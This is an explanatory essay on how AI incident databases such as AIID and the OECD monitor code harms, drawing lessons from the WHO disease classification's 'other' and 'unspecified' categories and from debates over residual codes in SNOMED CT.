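# "Other" and "unspecified" in AI incident coding: what the classification of diseases teaches

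## How AI incidents and diseases are recorded

AI incident coding sorts recorded harms from artificial intelligence into categories so that people can count and compare the harms and follow them over time. Several organisations keep public collections of these harms, and researchers have drawn up lists of categories for the kinds of harm, system and failure involved. Eventually, people using any such list have to classify an event that its writers did not anticipate.

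Public health has had this problem for much longer. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to report what their people die of. It descends from nineteenth-century tables of causes of death, and most of its headings include a place for "other" cases and one for "unspecified" cases. Knowing how incident and disease records are made helps in deciding whether AI incident databases should copy that arrangement.

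### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules and defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part.

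"Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim without judging whether the claims are true. A near harm is an event that could easily have hurt someone if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. To assess the AI's role, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI programme leaks staff data because of ordinary, badly set access controls, the event falls outside the database, even if the story repeatedly mentions AI.

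The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The example of the robot and the quick-witted worker is therefore an incident in AIID but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

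*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these definitions with others and found them inconsistent on whether harm that never happened counts. Two collections can therefore include different events from the same week's news, even before anyone assigns categories. Legislators have mostly written narrower definitions, of "serious" or "critical" incidents.

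### Four public collections

Anyone may submit a document to the AI Incident Database (AIID). A human editor enters it as a report, then either attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one, so one incident may have many reports. Editors normally treat a lawsuit that follows a crash as another report on the crash, not as a second incident. To be included, an event must be specific, involve an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, include harm or credible near harm, and rest on adequate evidence. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1697.

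Two years after the public launch, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog in the review queue of submissions about risks that had not yet turned into events. These submissions did not fit the definition in the entry rules, which the paper called "eventy". Editors now file them separately as "issues".

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gets its records from a news feed. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day relate to AI. One language model removes the clusters that appear irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. AIM then checks the larger model's label against the individual articles and uses the most common label among them. Another model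 writes the title and summary, fills in the type of harm, the severity and the country, and helps to merge duplicates. The OECD gives inconsistent figures for how many records this produces, about 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another. It also warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that runs for months may be recorded more than once.

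AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has the broadest scope of the four, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and grew into an independent public-interest repository. Like AIID, it accepts submissions from the public.

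The MIT AI Incident Tracker recodes incidents from AIID and doesn't gather its own. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the tool behind it, which uses a language model to read the raw AIID reports and assign categories to them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* counts 1,600 incidents classified this way. Each incident is classified under five taxonomies. "Taxonomy" is the usual word in AI for any scheme of categories applied to incidents, harms or risks, whether or not it covers every case. Because the tracker uses AIID's records, it also has their gaps in coverage. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in AIID, and they tell researchers not to treat it as a census.

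### From a news story to a coded record

Coding means assigning a case to a category on a fixed list. A recent AIID record shows the steps. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient who had agreed to let an AI "scribe" transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up, added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. AIID's editors entered the article as a report and opened Incident 1695, writing in its title that the scribe "reportedly" added the claim.

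The editor then fills in the descriptive fields, which record who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm, and which systems were involved. Under the editors' rules, the editor would list the medical practice as the deployer and patients as a harmed class. The editor must not guess who made the software if the article does not identify the maker.

Once the incident has been described, the coder has to categorize it. One of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies divides AI risk into seven domains, and the database's page for that taxonomy lists 261 incidents under AI system safety, failures and limitations, 109 under misinformation, and 76 under privacy and security. A coder could reasonably put the scribe incident in any of these three, because the scribe malfunctioned, it produced a false statement about a real person, and the statement was in a confidential medical file.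 But the coder has to choose one. That domain's total then rises by one, and the table doesn't show the urologist, the mushrooms or the patient's distress.

Aggregation groups cases into broader categories so that people can count and compare them, but it loses that detail. How much is lost depends on the scheme's granularity, or how finely it divides cases. Seven domains are a coarse division. A finer scheme could separate false entries in medical notes from invented citations in court filings, but each category would hold fewer cases.

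Sometimes a coder lacks the facts to choose a category, for example because a press report doesn't include what kind of model was running. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical detail is unavoidable.

### Lists of causes of death

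People were grouping deaths for statistical purposes long before medicine could explain most of them. The historical chapter of WHO's *ICD-10* (2004), the manual for the tenth revision of the ICD, starts its history with John Graunt, who worked in the seventeenth century from the London Bills of Mortality, the city's published tallies of deaths. Graunt wanted to know what share of children born alive died before the age of six, but the bills gave no ages. He therefore added up all the deaths under headings such as thrush, convulsions, rickets, and "teeth and worms", which he took to be deaths of small children, and half the deaths from smallpox, measles and a few other causes. His estimate was 36%, and later evidence suggests that it was a good one despite the limits of the headings.

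William Farr was the first medical statistician at the General Register Office of England and Wales, which opened in 1837. He complained that doctors had three or four names for each disease and used each name for three or four different diseases. This made counts of deaths by disease unreliable, and comparisons between towns even more so. In 1853 the first International Statistical Congress, meeting in Brussels, asked Farr and Marc d'Espine of Geneva to prepare a uniform list of causes of death for all countries.

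Farr and D'Espine each presented a classification to the congress in 1855. Farr's arranged deaths under five groups: epidemic diseases, constitutional diseases, local diseases by part of the body, developmental diseases, and the results of violence. D'Espine's sorted diseases by their nature, as gouty, herpetic and so on. The congress adopted a compromise list of 139 headings. Later congresses revised it four times by 1886, mostly along Farr's lines, but it was never universally accepted.

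The list that did catch on came from Jacques Bertillon, head of the statistical services of the City of Paris. His committee presented it to the International Statistical Institute in Chicago in 1893, in versions of 44, 99 and 161 titles. Several countries and many cities adopted it. In 1900, delegates from 26 countries met in Paris to revise it and agreed that it should be revised every ten years. WHO took over with the sixth revision in 1948, which extended the scheme from causes of death to illness in general. The current revision is the eleventh, ICD-11.

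Even Bertillon's longest list has far fewer headings than there are causes of death. The statisticians kept it short so that they could compare deaths across places. A death in Paris and a death in San Luis Potosí, one of the first places in the Americas to use the list, can go into the same column only if both offices use the same heading. Broader headings also make yearly totals more stable. When a heading covers only a handful of deaths a year, its total fluctuates by chance, so WHO suggests that small countries use broader groups or pool several years.

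If the tracker's 1,600 AI incidents were spread evenly over seven domains, each domain would hold about 230. With 500 codes, each code would hold about three incidents across all the database's years, which is too few to show a trend.

### Classification and nomenclature

Farr used "nomenclature" and "classification" rather freely, but the ICD-10 manual separates them. A statistical classification, built for counting, is a limited list of mutually exclusive categories that together cover every case. A disease gets its own category if it is common or especially important to public health, and the rest share categories with related conditions. A nomenclature, or terminology, is built for recording detail and gives each distinct concept its own entry. In WHO's words, "it is the element of grouping" that distinguishes a statistical classification from a nomenclature.

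A nomenclature of AI harms might have an entry for a false statement of drug use that an AI medical scribe adds to a patient's notes. A statistical classification would more likely group the case with wrong credit files and mistaken police flags, under a category such as "false personal records".

A limited list that must cover everything needs a residual category, which holds cases that belong under a heading but have no specific category there. The ICD separates conditions that are known but not listed from those that are poorly described, and WHO wants as few conditions as possible assigned to either group.

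A nomenclature has no residual classes. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) explains that people using a terminology can report only items already defined in it, whereas the residual classes of a classification ensure that every case can be placed somewhere. WHO treats the two as complementary, and ICD-11 combines elements of both.

### When no category fits

When an AI system harms someone in a way that no code describes, the people running the database have four options, each with a drawback.

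Coders can stretch an existing category to fit a case. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested language models as coders in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), it required each model to pick one of the seven domains for every incident. A case that fits none of the seven is still counted in one of them, and the totals don't distinguish it from the cases that fit well.

The AI Incident Database's editors expanded their controlled vocabulary in October 2026 to cover AI agent systems and AI coding assistants, among other things. But they do not require anyone to fill in missing system tags on old records. A chart of "AI agent" incidents could therefore rise partly because the label is new.

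Coders can leave the field blank. Atherton and McGregor prefer this to an "Unknown" tag when the sources do not support even a general description of who was involved. A blank keeps empty labels out of the counts, but it could also mean that nobody looked, or that the coder looked and found nothing suitable on the list.

Coders can put a case that fits no listed category into a residual one, which keeps the total complete and shows that the list fell short. But residual categories can grow large. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if incidents were coded today with a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, most would fall under "other".

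There are three broad positions on how to classify AI incidents. One is to follow the ICD, with a limited list of grouped categories and explicit places for "other specified" and "unspecified" cases. Another is to give every distinct harm its own code and group the codes only when somebody needs a count. The third, which is closest to what AIID does now, is to keep several taxonomies side by side, each suited to a different question, since reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. Farr had some sympathy for this last view. In 1856 he wrote that the physician, the pathologist and the jurist might each legitimately classify diseases in the way that best served their own inquiries.

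## The case for grouped categories with "other" and "unspecified"

The first argument for the ICD's design is that a count has to include every case exactly once. Someone who wants to know how many people died of intestinal infections last year needs a table that lists each of those deaths once. If a death appears under two headings, the table's total will be higher than the number of people who died, and if no heading fits it, the total will be lower. The list also has to be short enough for offices in many countries to use it in the same way. The UN Statistics Division applies the rule that every case belongs in exactly one place to all kinds of statistical classifications, including those outside medicine.

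WHO treats residual categories as a consequence of these requirements, since a short list can cover everything only if some of its lines mean "anything else under this heading". The alternative is headings so broad that nothing falls outside them, such as "infection", but a table of those would be of little use for planning a vaccination campaign.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 bacterial intestinal infections in a year. Twelve are cholera, 48 belong to other categories on the list, 25 are caused by bacteria that aren't on the list, and 15 are recorded only as "bacterial". If the list has no residual categories, the last 40 cases drop out. The hospital's total falls to 60, and cholera's share rises from 12% to 20%, though the number of cholera cases hasn't changed. A hospital with a worse laboratory would lose more cases and so seem to have fewer infections. With residual categories, the two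 hospitals can at least compare their totals for bacterial intestinal infections, even if one of them can't say much about the bacteria.

Residual categories also save time when a condition is new. A coder using the ICD can file the case in one the same day, whereas a terminology would first need a new entry. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems* (2004), the ICD-10 manual, also sets aside codes U00 to U49 for new diseases of uncertain cause.

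### One place for each condition

Many conditions could reasonably go in more than one category. Cancer of the oesophagus, for example, is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system. The AI scribe incident raised the same difficulty, with three defensible domains. ICD coders don't have to choose, because WHO has already put oesophageal cancer with the cancers in its list. Aymé, Bellet and Rath (2015), in *Rare diseases in ICD11*, explain that each disease was historically allowed only one position to avoid double counting.

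WHO classifies diseases mainly by cause. Infections, cancers and injuries have their own chapters, which take priority over the chapters for parts of the body in cases of doubt. If the arguments for two places are equally good, the condition stays where earlier revisions had it. WHO kept skin wounds with injuries, despite a proposal to move them to the chapter on skin diseases, because preventing a wound means dealing with its cause. Stroke moved from the circulatory chapter in ICD-10 to the neurological chapter in ICD-11. Harrison, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *ICD-11*, think having suitable categories for stroke matters more than which chapter they are in, though they acknowledge that some people feel strongly about the chapter.

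Deaths need a further rule, because a death certificate may mention several conditions and the main table records only one cause per death. WHO counts the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. If a person with type 2 diabetes dies in a diabetic coma, the death counts under diabetes. WHO chose this definition because public health measures prevent deaths by breaking the chain, and the earliest link is usually the most useful to know.

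WHO concedes that some of its instructions for coding deaths "may appear wrong or questionable from a purely medical perspective" and tells countries to follow them anyway. A national office that finds an apparent error should report it to WHO and not correct it in the meantime. This makes sense if the purpose is comparison, because countries' figures remain comparable when they all share an error, but not when one country corrects it alone.

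### How a coder chooses

In WHO's procedure for electronic coding, the coder types the doctor's term from the record into a search tool and picks the matching or closest term. The coder then checks the notes for that category, the group above it and the chapter. The notes list "inclusions", which are examples of what belongs there, and "exclusions", which are conditions that belong somewhere else.

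If the list has a specific category for the condition, the coder uses it. If the record is precise but the list has no matching category, the coder uses the "other specified" category under the closest heading, whose code ends in Y. If the record lacks the detail needed to choose, the coder uses "unspecified", whose code ends in Z. A few crowded chapters also use F and G because WHO did not have enough codes. ICD-10 mostly used .8 and .9 for the same purposes.

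Bacterial intestinal infections are a good example. Find-A-Code's *Bacterial intestinal infections*, a commercial copy of this part of WHO's list, has ten specific categories, including cholera and typhoid fever, followed by the two residuals. Three patients with diarrhoea might be coded as follows.

| What the record states | What the coder finds in the list | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis due to Campylobacter | A category for exactly this | 1A06 |
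| Enteritis due to Pseudomonas aeruginosa | No category for this bacterium | 1A0Y, other specified |
| Bacterial enteritis | Several categories that might apply | 1A0Z, unspecified |

The second patient's doctors know what is wrong, so only a longer list would have allowed a more exact code. The third patient's hospital needed a laboratory result or a fuller note, which a longer list would not supply. If both patients were coded as "other or unknown", a statistician who saw that category growing couldn't tell whether to revise the list or ask hospitals for better records. A blank field in the AI Incident Database is ambiguous in the same way.

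In ICD-11, a vague record needs an "unspecified" code because coders can't assign the larger headings. WHO calls these headings blocks, and they exist for adding up totals and have no codes for coders to use. "Unspecified" is in effect a version of the heading that coders can assign. For example, CISMeF's *Bacterial intestinal infections*, from a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, gives the heading only a block label, L2-1A0, and lists the codes 1A0Y and 1A0Z beside it.

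Before using "other specified", the coder has to check that the condition has no category elsewhere. Helicobacter pylori, a bacterium that infects the stomach and duodenum, isn't among the ten specific categories. The exclusion notes list gastritis caused by H. pylori under DA42.1 and duodenal ulcers associated with it under DA63.1, both among the digestive diseases. A coder who skipped the notes and put these cases in the residual category, 1A0Y, would inflate it and undercount ulcers.

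The contents of the two residuals are a little messier than the rule suggests. Find-A-Code's *1A0Y Other specified bacterial intestinal infections* includes infections due to Enterobacter and Klebsiella oxytoca, as expected, but also "neonatal bacterial intestinal infection", which specifies the patient's age rather than a bacterium. Find-A-Code's *1A0Z Bacterial intestinal infections, unspecified* includes intestinal infection due to Salmonella, even though that term names a bacterium. This is probably because the list divides Salmonella infections into typhoid, paratyphoid and the rest, and a coder can't tell from the word "Salmonella" alone which of these the patient has. So a record can contain a good deal of information and still count as unspecified if it lacks the fact on which the list divides cases.

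A residual category can also contain other residual categories. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *ICD-Code A04* shows that the ICD-10 heading A04 is "Other bacterial intestinal infections". It contains A04.4, for "other" intestinal infections due to E. coli, and A04.8, for "other specified" infections. Each "other" excludes a different set of named categories, so the word means little to someone who can't see them.

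### "Not elsewhere classified" and "not otherwise specified"

Two older phrases, "not elsewhere classified" (NEC) and "not otherwise specified" (NOS), still appear in the ICD, usually as abbreviations. NEC in a category's title means that some specific forms of the condition are classified elsewhere in the list. For example, a coder should use NF09, "Adverse effects, not elsewhere classified", only after finding that no more specific option fits.

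"Not otherwise specified" (NOS) describes a record in which the doctor wrote a term such as "bacterial enteritis" and added nothing to narrow it down. WHO equates NOS with "unspecified" and tells coders to use it only when it is quite clear that the record contains nothing that would support a more specific code.

Doctors often use a general name for the most common form of a disease and add a qualifier only for the rarer forms. "Pharyngitis", for example, usually means acute pharyngitis. The ICD has therefore sometimes assigned unqualified terms to a specific category, on the assumption that the doctor meant the common form. These assumptions can become outdated. Before the eighth revision, coders attributed an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause to syphilis, so the syphilis figures included some patients whose doctors had never mentioned the disease. In ICD-11, WHO has assigned most "not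 otherwise specified" terms to the unspecified categories, so that analysts can make their own assumptions later.

The people who built ICD-11 don't use the labels NOS ("not otherwise specified") and NEC ("not elsewhere classified") consistently. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) equates NOS with "other" and NEC with "other specified", while WHO's guide ties NOS to "unspecified". A coder who learned the terms from one document could misread the other. It is safer to ask whether the record is precise and whether the list has a matching category than to rely on the abbreviations.

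### Groups with no "other"

Some groups have no "other" category because nothing could go in it. WHO's example is a condition that is either congenital or acquired, meaning the patient had it from birth or developed it later. The group still needs "unspecified" because the doctor may not have recorded which.

WHO also leaves residual categories out of some groups of chronic conditions that follow medical procedures, such as limb swelling caused by surgical or radiotherapy damage to the lymphatic system. These groups come at the end of the chapters for parts of the body and contain only very specific conditions. A coder who finds a condition unlisted there can presumably use the chapter's ordinary categories.

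Chute and Çelik explain that an algorithm adds the residual categories, "other" and "unspecified", to every branch of a list by default, at all levels. The people who write the list can switch them off for particular categories where they make no sense.

### What earns a condition its own category

If every unlisted condition can go into "other specified", WHO needs some way of deciding which conditions shouldn't have to. It uses five tests.

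Epidemiological evidence is how often a condition appears in coded records of deaths and illness. Clinical evidence comes from the medical specialties, which have to show that the disease is real and distinct. For granularity, WHO asks what minimum level of detail people actually report and find useful in death statistics or primary care. A distinction that only a research laboratory can make would have difficulty meeting this criterion. Continuity favours keeping the detail that earlier revisions had, and parsimony is the need to limit how many categories countries must report.

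The tests can conflict. A specialist society may have good clinical evidence for dividing one disease into six, but parsimony counts against all six. Continuity may preserve a category that few people now use. WHO's list sets no threshold for any of the tests, so committees must weigh them case by case.

The ICD-10 manual says that WHO gave some conditions their own categories because they were severe or because public health measures could do something about them, not only because they were frequent. A disease like cholera can therefore keep a category in countries that hardly ever see it. A health ministry wants to know about one case of cholera much more than about one case of Pseudomonas enteritis.

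The frequency test relies on coded data, but all the conditions in a residual category share the same code. If Pseudomonas enteritis became ten times as common, the code counts would show only that 1A0Y had grown. Finding out why would require a record of which conditions were coded there. ICD-11 has a general way of keeping that record, which ICD-10 lacked.

### Keeping the detail underneath

ICD-11 separates its database of medical concepts from the list used for counting. The database, called the foundation, contains diseases, injuries, symptoms and related things at any level of detail, from "injury of the arm" to "laceration of the skin of the thumb". WHO draws a shorter list of statistical categories, called a tabular list, from the foundation.

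The foundation is much larger than the main tabular list, which has about 15,000 categories. Harrison and colleagues put the foundation at about 80,000 entries and 40,000 synonyms, while Chute and Çelik give about 70,000 concepts. The tabular list's index has more than 120,000 clinical terms, or roughly eight for each category.

In the foundation, an entry can have several parents, so stomach cancer belongs under both cancers and digestive diseases. A tabular list gives each category a single parent, because otherwise it would count the same patient twice. To make a tabular list, WHO picks the entries that will become categories and decides how many levels the list will have. The rest of the detail stays in the foundation. *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* (Chute, 2018) compares the cut-off to a shoreline, with rare subtypes of disease below it. In the tabular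 list these subtypes fall into a residual category, but each still has its own entry in the foundation.

WHO draws several tabular lists from the same foundation. Besides the main list, it has one for primary care in poor settings, a short one for countries just starting to collect causes of death, and one for "verbal autopsy", in which interviewers ask relatives about a death that no doctor certified. Because the lists share the same source entries, statisticians can translate between them reliably.

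The residuals are an exception because, as Harrison and colleagues explain, they aren't part of the foundation and have meaning only within a particular list. On a short list that names only cholera and typhoid, for example, Campylobacter infection would be "other", but on the main list it has its own category. Comparing the two lists' "other" totals would be pointless, as would comparing the "other" columns of two AI incident databases with different taxonomies.

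Every entry in the foundation also has a permanent identifier, separate from its code. The code shows where a category sits in the list, so WHO may have to change it if the category moves. The identifier is deliberately meaningless and stays the same whether the concept has its own category, shares one or moves to another chapter. A residual has no entry of its own, so its identifier is based on another entry's. For example, the identifier for "duodenal ulcer, unspecified" is the one for duodenal ulcer with the word "unspecified" attached.

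WHO states that it includes terms in the foundation for indexing and for describing how concepts relate, and that including a term doesn't mean it approves of a particular condition. Doctors can therefore record a disputed diagnosis without WHO having to rule on it first. The AI Incident Database's editors similarly record alleged harms without first ruling on them.

ICD-11 also lets coders add detail by combining several codes, which reduces the need for new categories.

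### Three fields for every case

The foundation helps only if each case record includes a reference to it. WHO therefore recommends that electronic systems store the health worker's exact words, the identifier of the closest ICD-11 entry, and the statistical code.

For the patient with Pseudomonas enteritis, the first field might read "enteritis, Pseudomonas aeruginosa in stool culture". The second would hold the identifier for enteritis due to that bacterium, and the third would hold 1A0Y. The annual table needs only the third field. A researcher who later wants to know how many of the 1A0Y cases involved Pseudomonas can search the second field without rereading the files. Someone who doubts the coding can check it against the first.

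The original wording matters most when a condition is new. The foundation has no entry for it yet, so the identifier can point only to something broader, and the code will be a residual. The doctor's words are the only field that shows what happened. If enough similar cases build up, somebody can find them by searching the text and propose a new entry.

The three-field record makes grouping reversible only for institutions that store more than the code. WHO describes the record as best practice for electronic documentation, but many places still work on paper. A hospital that passes on only "1A0Y" loses the identity of the bacterium as completely as it would have under ICD-10.

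### No lists to choose from

WHO's strictest rule for protecting the record is that software must not use lists or other prompts to guide people who are recording or coding a condition. WHO repeats the rule for death certificates, where an automated system must not offer the certifying doctor a list of causes. The rule exists because lists limit the range of diagnoses people report, which makes the record less accurate and less useful.

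A tired doctor who sees a menu of twenty causes of death will probably pick the closest match. The menu affects what is first recorded, so the original wording can't be used to correct the record later. Rare and new conditions are affected most because they are least likely to be on the menu. An "other" option helps a little, but only if the doctor scrolls down to it and types an explanation.

The rule is somewhat at odds with WHO's own coding tool. Chute and Çelik mention that the tool completes and suggests words, and WHO instructs coders to choose among the terms it displays. But the tool searches the whole index using words the coder has already taken from the record, whereas a menu presents a short set of answers before anyone has written anything. Suggested words could still steer a coder towards common terms, so the distinction between a search tool and a prompt is unclear.

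By this standard, an incident form that opens with a drop-down menu of harm types is a poor way to learn about new harms. Asking a language model to choose one of seven domains, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative did in its tests, has the same problem, although with seven domains and no index underneath, a coder could do little else. The AI Incident Database is better placed at the recording stage because its editors work largely from news stories, which journalists wrote without seeing the taxonomy.

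## The case for one code per concept

The people who most dislike "other" categories are those who build vocabularies for patient records rather than for tables of deaths. A code such as "Other specified bacterial intestinal infection" is of little use to a doctor treating a patient, or to software that checks a new prescription against the patient's diagnoses, because it doesn't identify the infection.

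*Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, published by James Cimino in 1998, lists twelve properties that a medical vocabulary should have. Software developers at the time kept inventing a new vocabulary for each system, so the systems couldn't exchange information. In one attempt to connect a patient record to a diagnostic program, the main obstacle was the mismatch between their vocabularies, even though the same developers had built both. Cimino wanted standard vocabularies that many systems could share, and one of the twelve properties was that they exclude "not elsewhere classified" terms.

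### A category defined by its neighbours

Nobody can properly define a catch-all term, though adding one is tempting because, as Cimino concedes, no vocabulary is complete all the time. "Pneumococcal pneumonia" has its own definition, a pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. A program that stores this definition and the fact that pneumonia occurs in the lung can infer that pneumococcal pneumonia does too. But "pneumonia, not elsewhere classified" can only mean a pneumonia that isn't any of the others on the list. Its meaning therefore changes when the list gains a category, even though its wording stays the same, which Cimino calls "semantic drift".

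In an invented example, a list has five categories for chatbot incidents, four specific ones and "other". In the first year, coders put ten incidents in "other". In six of those, a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, so the editors add a sixth category for false accusations. For simplicity, the mix of incidents is the same in the second year.

| Category | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
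| Wrong medical advice | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong legal advice | 20 | 20 |
| Leaked personal data | 25 | 25 |
| Abusive language | 15 | 15 |
| False accusation | not on the list | 6 |
| Other | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

"Other" falls by 60% in year 2, although chatbots are behaving exactly as before, because its meaning has changed from "none of these four" to "none of these five". Anyone who searches both years for "other" will get cases grouped under two different definitions.

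An analyst who knows about the change can add "false accusation" to "other" and get ten in both years. This kind of correction works if somebody keeps a history of the list and everyone who uses the data reads it. A nomenclature doesn't depend on such a history. Its coders would have put the six accusations under a broader concept in year 1, perhaps "harmful statement by a chatbot", and under the new, narrower one in year 2. A search for the broader concept finds both sets, because a false accusation is a kind of harmful statement.

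"Other" can also mean different things in two lists at the same time, as it does in WHO's short and long lists. *The Ontology-Epistemology Divide* (Bodenreider, Smith and Burgun, 2004) gives the example of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease. ICD-10 and another vocabulary, Clinical Terms Version 3, both have a category for cystic fibrosis with "other manifestations", but Clinical Terms also has one for patients without meconium ileus, a bowel blockage in newborns. If that extra category is medically sound, its patients belong under "other manifestations" in ICD-10 but not in Clinical Terms. Software that matches the two lists by category title would treat two different groups of patients as one.

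Defining a category by what it excludes can sometimes work. After blood banks began testing for hepatitis A and B in the 1970s, some patients still caught hepatitis from transfusions, and doctors called their disease "non-A non-B hepatitis". Bodenreider and colleagues think the name was far from ideal but caused no classification problems. Because the name specifies which types are excluded, its meaning didn't change when hepatitis C was discovered, and hepatitis C became one kind of non-A non-B hepatitis.

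Cimino uses the same disease to explain why old codes have to keep their old meanings. Nobody can infer that a patient diagnosed with non-A non-B hepatitis in 1980 had hepatitis C, so renaming the old code "hepatitis C" would put a diagnosis in the record that no doctor had made. The label "other" would probably be almost as stable as "non-A non-B" if it also listed the category's exclusions, or at least gave the version of the list the category belonged to.

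### Codes that never change meaning

SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology used in more than 80 countries, follows Cimino on this point. *Medical Vocabularies*, from SNOMED International, the organisation that maintains SNOMED CT, goes through the twelve requirements one by one. SNOMED International doesn't allow codes containing "not elsewhere classified", because each new specific code would narrow what they cover. It also requires that a code never change its meaning. When medical knowledge changes, the editors retire the old code and may offer a more precise replacement. The second rule more or less implies the first, since a residual code changes meaning whenever the list grows.

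SNOMED CT nevertheless started with thousands of residuals. It had absorbed older vocabularies, many of them early versions of lists for statistics on death and illness. SNOMED International's *Classification Derived Concept* attributes the residuals to a "closed world" view, in which the list must have a place for every disorder, including known ones it doesn't name. Under an open world view, a disorder's absence from the list means only that nobody has added it yet.

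The editors have been retiring these concepts. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) lists 9,011 concepts retired as "classification derived" by December 2025, and another 12,869 under the earlier label, "Limited". According to SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance*, the replacement is often the same concept without its "classification tail". For instance, "Colostomy, not otherwise specified" would become "colostomy".

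This goes further than Cimino did. Cimino objected to "not elsewhere classified" and explicitly set "not otherwise specified" apart. SNOMED International's editors remove both.

### Is "other" a logical error?

A second objection to "other specified" would hold even if the list never changed. In *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)*, Wan, Song and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 900 ICD terms in a form that a computer can reason about, linking each disease to its location, cause and course. They regard "other specified" as a logical error because every disease belongs to some specific class, so no class called "other" should exist, and its contents can move up to the parent class. They kept most of these terms only as obsolete entries, so that data coded under different versions of the ICD could still be translated, but they allow that an occasional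 "other specified" has a meaning worth preserving.

Bodenreider and colleagues make a similar complaint about "unspecified". One of their examples is "replacement of unspecified heart valve". The surgeon replaced a particular one of the heart's four valves, so "unspecified" describes the notes rather than the patient. If the notes don't record which valve it was, "heart valve replacement" already states everything that is known. They also found a term that combines both residuals, "Other specified respiratory tuberculosis, not otherwise specified."

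Wan and colleagues would keep many "unspecified" terms because they consider them more detailed than their parent terms. Bodenreider and colleagues have the stronger argument as far as the disease is concerned, since a doctor learns no more about the kidneys from "unspecified kidney failure" than from "kidney failure".

Della Mea, Almborg and colleagues (2023) used the same reasoning in *Harmonization of ICF Body Structures and ICD-11 Anatomic Detail*, when they matched body parts in the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) to the anatomical terms in ICD-11. The ICF is WHO's list for describing what people can do and how their bodies work. Of the 321 ICF entries, 103 (almost a third) were residuals, and the team skipped all of them as "semantically equivalent to the parent category". This was sensible for matching anatomy, because the "other" part of an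 eyeball is not a specific structure that anyone could find on an anatomical chart.

But two categories can be equivalent as concepts and still give different counts. Wan and colleagues tested their system on diagnoses from hospitals treating Covid-19 patients, and their figures for acute kidney failure are a convenient way to check this.

| Code | Title | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| N17 | Acute kidney failure (the heading itself) | 16 |
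| N17.0 | With tubular necrosis | 50 |
| N17.8 | Other | 30 |
| N17.9 | Unspecified | 211 |

If no patient appears twice and the coders used the residuals properly, the four rows add up to 307 cases. Moving "other" and "unspecified" up to the heading leaves 50 cases with tubular necrosis and 257 with plain acute kidney failure. The total is still 307, as the logical argument implies.

The merger would change the proportions. With separate codes, an analyst can work out that 50 of the 80 cases with a known type, or about 63%, involved tubular necrosis. After the merger, the only available figure would be 50 out of 307, or 16%, and the analyst couldn't tell how many of the remaining 257 cases were other diseases and how many were poorly documented. The merger would also hide the 30 cases that might justify a longer list. Wan and colleagues suggest that these may include kidney failure from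 poor blood supply, and that it would be better to define such conditions separately.

A defender of nomenclatures would reply that the 30 should never have been in "other". With a code for each type of kidney failure, the record would show exactly what the doctors found. This is a good reply whenever the code exists.

### What the vocabulary is for

Ingenerf and Giere answered Cimino the same year, in the same journal, with *Concept oriented Standardization and Statistics oriented Classification* (1998). They agreed that existing vocabularies had serious defects and that computers needed something better. But they objected that the twelve requirements left out the comparability of observations, which sound statistics depend on. They argued that a statistical classification serves a particular purpose and was never meant to represent clinical detail, so either statistical classifications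 aren't "controlled medical vocabularies" in Cimino's sense or the requirements are misleading. They thought that linking a classification to a system of concepts would be useful but wouldn't turn one into the other.

Cimino's paper gives them some support. Cimino wanted a vocabulary to serve many purposes, and listed capturing clinical findings, processing natural language, indexing records, indexing literature and representing medical knowledge. Counting deaths isn't on the list, although Cimino invites readers to add their own purposes. It would be hard to meet all twelve requirements with a vocabulary that also had to produce a yearly table with no missing cases.

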